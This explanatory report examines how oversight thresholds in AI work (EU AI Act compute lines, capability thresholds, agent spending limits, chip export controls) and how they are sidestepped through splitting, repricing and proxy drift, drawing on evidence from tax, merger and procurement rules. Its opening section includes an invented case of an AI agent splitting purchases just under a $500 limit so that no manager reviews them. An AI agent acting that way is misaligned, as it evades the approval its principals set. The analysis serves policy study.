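# Oversight Thresholds in AI: How Compute, Capability and Spending Limits Work and How They Are Sidestepped

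## The parts of a threshold trigger and the three ways around it

An oversight threshold places a duty or a check on the people responsible for an activity only when a measured quantity passes a stated value. Labour law, bank supervision and pollution control use such rules, and many of the rules that governments, developers and businesses have written for advanced AI work the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that brings more scrutiny to whoever surpasses the value. The whole rule is a threshold trigger, the quantity is its measure and the value is its line. In AI, the measure is usually the computation used to train a model, a dangerous ability that testers find in it, or the money and permissions that an AI agent uses.

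### Three cases close to a line

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, trained its V4-Pro language model on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% below 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer.

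The figure is rough, partly because the Commission offers the approximation for dense models, in which every parameter is used on every token. Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26, but DeepSeek's machines never did most of that arithmetic. The figure also covers only pre-training, the first and normally the largest stage. DeepSeek then made separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower data. It merged them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. The EU also counts compute used after pre-training, so V4-Pro's legal total could be above 10^25. Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning also came in just under 10^25, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

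Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes far less computation than training, but a popular model gives a great many answers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training.

The other two cases are invented, but they follow the pattern of real rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes in a survey of such frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish capability thresholds, which describe the dangerous abilities at which they promise stronger controls. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could give a novice serious help in making a known biological weapon. Its staff cannot observe that ability directly, so they run ten tests and treat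 the threshold as met if the model passes more than eight. The model passes eight, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards, even though it very nearly has the ability the threshold describes.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account, without a person directing each step. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $500 on a purchase without a manager's approval. The agent buys a software licence for $490 and another the next morning, and no manager hears of either purchase.

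### Taking a trigger apart

The three rules have the same five parts. Besides the measure and the line there is the unit of account, the thing whose total somebody compares with the line. There is the counting window, the period over which amounts add up. And there is the duty itself. If T stands for the line, the rule reads: the duty begins when the sum of the measure over the unit and window exceeds T. In symbols, for every activity *a* that belongs to the unit and falls in the window,

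Σ m(*a*) > T,

where m(*a*) is the amount that the activity adds to the count.

| Part | EU training-compute rule | Biology threshold (invented) | Agent limit (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Training operations | Tests passed | Dollars |
| Unit of account | One model | One model | One purchase |
| Counting window | The whole making of the model | One round of testing | The moment of payment |
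| Line (T) | 10^25 FLOP | 8 of 10 tests | $500 |
| Duty | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | Add safeguards | Ask a manager |

The unit and the window matter as much as T, though public argument tends to focus on T because numbers are easy to argue about. Ten purchases of $490 in a day come to $4,900, and under the company's rule none of them needs a manager's approval. If the limit applied to each agent's total spending per day, the second purchase would need approval. Bommasani and colleagues cite an American clean-air programme that requires factories in certain industries to have a permit if they emit, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. If the rule counted each chimney separately, or restarted the count each month, a large plant could drop out of the programme without cutting its emissions. Because the rule also covers what a factory could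 emit, an owner can't stay out of the programme merely by having a slow year.

### Why anyone draws a line, and what it costs

The main argument for thresholds is that they limit the burden of regulation on both organisations and officials. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulation should be proportionate, with burdens that match the risk and that organisations have the resources to bear. A threshold achieves this crudely, but it lets officials decide which rules apply to a firm without studying each one. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve.

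Ease of measurement matters more where people must work out for themselves whether a rule covers them. The Commission says it uses training compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose because many developers have to make that assessment and need conditions that are "simple to check". Developers also know their compute in advance, because they budget for it before training starts, so they can prepare for the duties or choose to stay below the threshold.

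In exchange, a threshold is less accurate. "Most risks vary continuously," Bommasani and colleagues write, but a threshold sorts models into just two groups. Two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations differ by 2% in training compute and probably not in any way a user could notice, yet only the second brings the extra duties.

The measures available earliest tend to be the least directly related to harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training, but can test a model only once it exists, and learns how many people depend on it only after release. A regulator who waits for the better measure loses the chance to influence the earlier steps. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules about training data, which are of little use if the developer learns only after deployment that they apply.

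*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on developers' self-reported figures. Outsiders can check these only roughly. Where a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. In mid-2025, there were 22 models that Epoch believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out being above it.

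These problems have not persuaded specialists to drop compute thresholds, but have made them more modest about what the thresholds are for. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, but says regulators should not use it in isolation to decide what safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, concluding that if policymakers use compute thresholds at all, the thresholds may work best as a cheap first filter. Both would use compute to select models for further scrutiny, and some error is tolerable at that stage as long as a closer look follows. The more harmful error is to miss a model that needs scrutiny, because nobody then examines it more closely.

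### The notch

A threshold also changes behaviour because the cost of crossing it comes all at once. Economists call this jump a notch. Suppose crossing a compute threshold costs a developer $5 million in duties, however small the excess, and each extra 10% of scale above the threshold is worth $1 million to the business.

If a project would naturally exceed the threshold by 30%, the extra scale is worth $3 million to the developer but crossing costs $5 million, so the developer saves $2 million by shrinking the project to fit. If the project would exceed the threshold by 60%, the extra scale is worth $6 million, and the developer gains $1 million by crossing. The gain equals the cost at 50%. If every developer faced these numbers and reasoned this way, there would be no projects between 100% and 150% of the threshold and a cluster of them just below it.

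So a notch on its own distorts only a limited range of project sizes. Developers with much bigger projects comply and carry on, which is roughly what a regulator would want. Projects that shrink to stay below the threshold may also lose some of their risk. Real duties and profits are less tidy than this, and a developer may care more about a reputation for compliance or avoiding a public dispute than about either.

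A developer that can divide the work may do better by splitting it than by crossing the line. If two projects at 80% of the line would serve as well as the project at 160%, with $2 million of duplicated effort, splitting would leave the developer $4 million ahead, compared with $1 million for crossing, without reducing the activity. Whether two halves serve as well as the whole depends on what the threshold measures. Two payments of $250 buy about as much as one of $500, but two models trained at 80% of the line may fall well short of one trained at 160%, which gives compute lines some natural protection that spending limits lack.

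### Splitting, repricing and proxy drift

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three assumptions behind a compute threshold: that developers or others can measure or report compute reliably, that the threshold separates higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. A fourth assumption is that the count includes all of the activity. Activity escapes a trigger when one of these assumptions fails.

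Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the line, with or without any intent to avoid it. Each part becomes a separate unit of account or falls in a separate counting window, so nobody adds up the total that would have exceeded T. Splitting is therefore mainly a problem for measures that accumulate, such as operations and dollars. It doesn't work on concentrations. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer gains nothing by making a toy in two halves, because each half has the same concentration as the whole. Test results are an intermediate case, since a developer could in principle spread dangerous abilities over several specialised models, none of which passes enough tests alone.

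Repricing leaves the activity whole but changes its valuation, the counting rule or the threshold, so that the same activity no longer reaches the threshold. In the formula, this is a change to m or to T. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of $100 million in training cost. A training run that cost $120 million would have been over it. If the price of computation then fell by a quarter, an identical run would have cost $90 million and been under it. The choice of counting rule can also move a run under a threshold based on operations. V4-Pro's figure changes by a factor of 33 depending on whether active or total parameters are counted. Counting active parameters is correct here because the inactive ones do no arithmetic, but other choices about what to count are less clear.

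Proxy drift is harder to see because the measure and the threshold stay the same and the count is accurate, but the amount of risk that a given count represents changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. If that rate held, performance that once took 10^25 operations would take 5 × 10^24 after nine months and 2.5 × 10^24 after eighteen, and a threshold of 10^25 would miss it both times. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation on each answer, which the count does not include. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold with the American one, since revoked, and finds that neither attaches any duty to inference.

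Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs after a threshold is set, and it can affect even a threshold that fit well at first. Specialised biology models illustrate a different problem, a poor fit from the outset, because compute was already a weak guide to their dangers when the EU chose its threshold. ESM3, a biology model that generates proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU figure. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use its power of designation, which lets it impose the duties on a model below the threshold.

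### Who does the sidestepping

A purchase can avoid triggering a threshold by design or by accident. An employee who knows about the $500 limit might tell the agent to buy a $900 licence as two purchases. If the seller happens to bill in two instalments, the agent makes the same two payments and the manager is just as unaware, but nobody has done anything wrong.

This kind of incidental sidestepping may well be common in AI, because developers have commercial reasons to use less computation whether or not a law counts it. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons' publication Out-Law that many models were probably above the EU threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". A company trying to save money on chips and a company trying to stay under 10^25 can end up with the same training run,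 so a regulator cannot infer the motive from the compute total alone.

A rule's author can also move activity out of scope. When the Commission drafted its guidelines, it proposed a figure for the training compute that would mark a model as general-purpose, and after a public consultation it changed that figure to 10^23. The draft's reference examples had included several models below that level, which the Commission removed on the ground that academic groups and research non-profits had built them for research only. Some models that the draft would have covered therefore fell outside the final indicator, though their developers had changed nothing. The Commission gave a reason for the change, and the rules provide for adjustment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the separate 10^25 line when technological developments require it. The change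 is still repricing, because the activity is the same and the duty no longer applies. A penalty for evasion would apply to the employee who divided the licence fee, but not to the seller's instalments, DeepSeek's efficiency or the Commission's new figure.

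## Measured avoidance at older thresholds and in chip export rules

Avoidance is easiest to measure where thousands of people or firms face the same threshold for years and officials record each case. Employment law, public procurement, merger control and income tax all meet these conditions, and economists have used the records to estimate how many people or firms change what they do, or what they report, to stay on the more favorable side of a threshold. No AI rule has yet produced comparable data. The closest case is the US control on exports of AI chips, where a company designed chips to fit under a published limit and officials then rewrote the limit.

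### How bunching works

Bunching is an excess of cases just below a threshold, usually with a gap just above it. Researchers who use it to measure avoidance assume that, without the rule, the number of cases would change smoothly across the threshold. For example, without a rule that applies at 50 employees, firms with 49 employees should be only slightly more common than firms with 50.

A researcher sorts the cases into narrow bins by size, sets aside the bins near the line, fits a smooth curve to the rest and extends it across the omitted range. The curve estimates what the distribution would have looked like without the line. If c_j is the number of cases in bin *j* and ĉ_j is the number on the curve, then

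excess = Σ (c_j − ĉ_j), over the bins just below the line,

missing = Σ (ĉ_j − c_j), over the bins just above it.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 contracts in every bin. The two bins below the line hold 120 and 180, and the three above it hold 30, 80 and 90. The excess below the line and the shortfall above it are both 100, as expected if buyers only moved contracts from above the line to just below it. If the shortfall were larger than the excess, buyers might have cancelled some projects or shrunk them so much that they fell below those two bins.

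The researcher excludes the data near the threshold, so the curve there is a guess. Thresholds are also often round numbers, where cases cluster even without a rule, so a careful study also looks at round numbers that have no rule attached, or at the same number before the rule began. Even then, the chart can't show whether a contract is really smaller or only its stated value was lowered.

### Firms, contracts and taxpayers

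Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, the employer must set up a works council, and large layoffs become more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen studied all French firms between 1995 and 2007. Starting from a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms, they estimated that the duties would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce the distortion in firm sizes they saw around 50 employees.

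The distortion at 50 employees is visible in the data, but the estimated harm to the whole economy is much less certain because it depends heavily on assumptions about French wages. The published paper puts the loss at 3.4% of GDP in its main case and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. An earlier version by Garicano and colleagues, using data from 2002 to 2007, put it below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. A headcount of 49 also doesn't show how a firm stayed below the threshold. It may have stopped growing, hired contractors or put its next employees in a second company.

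In procurement, those subject to a threshold have more control over the measured value, because a public buyer estimates a contract's value before inviting bids. A Czech reform let public bodies avoid open competition by preselecting potential contractors for contracts below new thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found bunching just below those thresholds in construction and services, and less of it in goods. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies with hidden owners. This doesn't prove corruption in any one contract, since the method detects an excess of contracts below the threshold but doesn't identify which ones were manipulated. It does make it harder to believe that the buyers as a group merely wanted less paperwork.

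The Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) applied the same procedure to Italian procurement, separating buyers by type. One large state-owned company, which manages projects across the country, showed clear signs of manipulation, while local administrations and smaller central bodies seemed to manipulate much less. A buyer that runs many tenders has more practice with the rules and more to gain from learning where the threshold is.

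The tax evidence helps explain why bunching can understate the incentive. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem, in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), studied Pakistan's income tax, under which crossing a line raised the rate on all of a person's income, including the part below the line. If the rate jumps from 5% to 7.5% above 300,000 rupees, a person who reports exactly 300,000 keeps 285,000, while one who reports 305,000 keeps about 282,000. Crossing the line increases take-home income only once reported income passes roughly 308,100. A taxpayer between 300,000 and 308,100 could earn less and take home more, so a fully informed and flexible taxpayer would never have an income in that range.

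Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below the lines in Pakistan's administrative tax records, but most of the taxpayers one would expect in the losing range stayed in it. Some presumably did not know the schedule, and others could not easily change their income. Kleven and Waseem used the number who stayed to estimate these frictions, and calculated that the response would have been far larger without them. Low avoidance at a threshold may therefore partly reflect ignorance of the rule, and avoidance could increase as people learn it or hire advisers who know it. The data also record declared income, so bunching can come from under-reporting as well as from earning less.

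### Raising the line for mergers

Since 1976, American companies have had to tell the government about large acquisitions before completing them. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* explains that rivals previously carried out "midnight mergers", hoping their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out. Deals below a minimum size are exempt. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, amendments that took effect in 2001 raised that minimum from $15 million to $50 million, and it was adjusted in later years.

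*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared deals that the higher threshold had newly exempted from notification with larger deals. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. The higher threshold hid mergers that would have happened anyway, and it also led companies to make deals that the prospect of review had been preventing.

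The design depends on larger deals being a fair comparison. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, notes that the sample covers a very wide range of values and includes many mega-mergers, and tests whether the results hold despite this. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that a rise in small mergers does not establish any damage to competition.

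Research on dialysis clinics answers that objection for one industry. Mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and they concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. According to Microeconomic Insights, requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. The benefits would exceed the costs even if these estimates were far off, but few industries will be as sensitive to a local merger, because dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it.

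Some companies also adjust deals to stay below the notification threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) summarises a study of acquisitions that companies appear to have manipulated to avoid notification. After these deals, the share prices of the buyer's competitors rose, and so did product prices where the buyer had acquired a rival. Investors normally have little reason to welcome a stronger rival to their company, so the rise in share prices suggests they expected the whole market to become less competitive.

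### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must add together transactions they know are for the same person on the same business day, so two $6,000 deposits on a Monday trigger a report, but one $9,000 deposit on Monday and another on Tuesday do not. Congress addressed this gap in 1986 by making it a separate offence, now at 31 U.S.C. 5324, to break up transactions in order to evade the report, even if the money does not come from crime.

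In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered what such a person must know to be convicted. Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After learning that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000. The law then punished only "willful" violations, and the Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was itself illegal. It reversed his conviction. Congress removed that requirement for structuring later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person knew of the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

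An offence based on purpose can cover conduct that a numerical rule could catch only by also catching many ordinary deposits. But investigators see the deposits before they see evidence of the purpose, and honest businesses produce similar patterns. For example, a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises has good reason to deposit its takings before they reach that amount.

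In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found serious problems in a sample of structuring investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The government had seized property in all of them, mostly from 2012 to 2014. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to come from lawful businesses, such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellers. The government had taken $17.1 million in 231 of these cases. It did not need to convict anyone, because civil forfeiture is an action against the property. Investigators had often failed to look into owners' reasonable explanations.

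The finding shows how far enforcement had moved from the crimes that the reports were meant to expose. It covers only seizures, so it doesn't give the share of all small deposits that officials wrongly suspected, and some owners of lawful money may well have broken the structuring law. The IRS had already announced in 2014 that it would generally stop pursuing lawful money in such cases, and Congress wrote a similar limit on IRS seizures into law in 2019.

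### Chips built to fit under the line

Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad without a government licence. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, placed such controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it crossed both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the speed at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, which Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second.

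Measuring both processing speed and connection speed made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, and a slow connection can leave fast processors idle. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by lowering just one number.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, did this within about a month. Its A100 carried out 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, which Nvidia offered to Chinese customers, had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later did the same with the faster H100, producing the H800. This was open and legal, and Nvidia stated publicly that the A800 met the government's test.

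| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Under the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The slower connection mattered less than the Bureau of Industry and Security had assumed when it wrote the rule. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers put a lot of work into keeping the processors busy despite the slower links. By October 2023, the bureau had learned that some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

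The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that connection speed would no longer help determine whether a chip was restricted. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, which covered the A800 and H800. The bureau also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

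Without the density test, a designer could avoid the 4,800 line by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones, and a buyer could get the same total performance by buying more of them. Splitting a chip in three divides both its score and its area by three, so its density stays the same. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed chips in its most restricted tier if they had a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600, and a third of an A100 would meet both conditions. Chips scoring below 1,600 are exempt from the density test, presumably because a rule with no floor would catch many small, ordinary chips.

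A second tier covered weaker chips that were still useful for training. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. This made the notch less sharp, since a chip just under the top threshold still attracted some scrutiny. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt up to a score of 4,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a version of its RTX 4090 graphics card that scored about 4,700 instead of 5,300.

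Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fell below the second tier. That tier started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at a score of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, so it was just over 1% below the 2,400 score threshold and 9% below the 3.2 density threshold. It was much slower than an H100 at arithmetic but could read its memory faster. That suited it to inference, where reading memory often takes longer than doing the calculations. The 2023 rule set no threshold for memory speed.

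In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well, although the chip exceeded no published threshold. This resembled the European Commission's power of designation. By July, according to Nvidia, officials had promised to grant the licences. Restricting a single product lets officials act without waiting for a new formula, but it gives companies that have designed products around a published threshold less reason to trust the next one.

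### From chips to remote access

A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 15 January 2026, then loosened the controls. It ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, scores about 20,900, so officials appear to have set the new limit to include products already on sale.

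That rule contains an unusual defence against redesign. A chip qualifies only if it was already commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't build a new one to score 20,999. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they leave. These conditions make the threshold much harder to exploit, but they also make it out of date as soon as a new generation of chips goes on sale.

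These export rules did not settle what happens when a Chinese company rents chips instead of buying them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. One exception let each final recipient receive chips with a combined performance score of up to 26.9 million per calendar year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s at roughly 15,800 each. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and never enforced it.

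The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three years after the bureau first asked for comments. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold for significant computing power is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, is exempt.

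The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning centres that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. Much will depend on how a link is defined. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the government would count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Separating it could reduce an operator's count or just make the count easier to calculate.

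The duty to get a licence can also begin after a sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Most duties in the 2022 and 2023 chip rules applied at export, when nobody may yet know who will use the chips.

As of December 2026, the remote-access rule is in force, but its practical effect is still unclear. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and extended licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Its summary mentions no change to January's policy of considering H200 exports case by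 case.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The older cases make it reasonable to expect some avoidance at any AI threshold that costs money to cross, but measuring it would be much harder. Suppose a smooth curve predicts four models in the band just below a compute threshold and researchers find seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in nine. If the curve predicted 400 and they found 700, chance would not plausibly explain the difference. France has enough firms for a comparison on that larger scale, but only a few dozen models have come near the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

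Measurement error makes this worse. French firms' headcounts are exact enough to tell 49 employees from 50, but outsiders' estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of two. An error that large would scatter a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 across both sides of the threshold. Exact figures from developers would remove the scatter, but there would still be too few models.

Waiting for more models would not help much either. Garicano and colleagues could combine 13 years of data because an employee was much the same unit of measurement in 2007 as in 1995, but the measure used in the chip rule changed after one year. Frontier developers have been training with more compute each year, so the number of models expected near a fixed threshold changes even if nobody avoids it.

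When only a few companies are involved, officials can look at each case directly. The bureau didn't need a bunching study to discover the A800, because Nvidia put it on sale with its specifications. A training run is less visible, because its developer can reduce the compute without announcing a product. The companies also have expert lawyers and engineers, so they are unlikely to stay in the losing range out of ignorance, as many Pakistani taxpayers did.

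The merger result may be the most useful for governments considering raising a compute threshold, because it concerns mergers that the old threshold had discouraged. Wollmann could still count exempt mergers because companies announce many of them and commercial databases list them. Developers do not have to notify the Commission when they train a model below 10^25 FLOP. If the EU raised its threshold, officials would need another way to find the newly exempt models before they could tell whether developers were taking more risks with them.

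## Training compute in law: what is counted and what follows

The EU's AI Act imposes duties at two levels of training compute. A model trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP usually counts as a general-purpose AI model, and its provider must document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also look for serious dangers and reduce them. California and New York have set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, as a US executive order did before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

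A provider is any person or organisation, anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### The 10^23 indicator

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines add a simpler indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

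The threshold is based on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the only one clearly below the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters was above it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the largest model.

The 10^23 FLOP indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if training it took less than 10^23. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

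Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law waives some of the documentation duties for free open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk.

### Crossing 10^25

The legal test for systemic risk depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

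The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how it reached that figure. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep track of its compute in case the total later exceeds it.

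Training compute is counted per model, and the Commission defines a model broadly. Everything the provider does to a model from the large pre-training run onwards belongs to the same model, even after release, so giving an updated version a new name does not restart the count. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

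The Act can also apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. According to the European Commission's FAQ, using a model in internal processes can count as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that unreleased models are out of scope.

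A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model does not pose systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, and the evidence can include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it sees safeguards as a way to manage risks that the model still poses.

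The duties continue while officials consider the provider's arguments. If officials accept them, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, though the provider must notify them again if the facts change substantially. Since the most advanced models keep improving, providers should find it easier each year to argue that a model just over the 10^25 threshold doesn't belong in the category.

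The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, data, abilities and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

The duties for a model designated this way begin when its provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The duties then date back to when the model met the legal test, and the provider may face a fine.

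### Has the line moved, or has anyone been designated?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold. The main changes listed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) are later dates for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, and new prohibitions on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content.

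The Commission could still change the threshold through a delegated act, which would not require another vote on the whole Act. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which reflects the Omnibus's new dates, still lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission may adapt. As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced a new figure.

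The Commission has not announced a designation either. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission had postponed work on more detailed criteria for designating models. It can still designate models under the criteria already in the law. Any designation should eventually become public, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

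### Duties and enforcement

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks throughout the models' lives, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Open-source developers have these duties too. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

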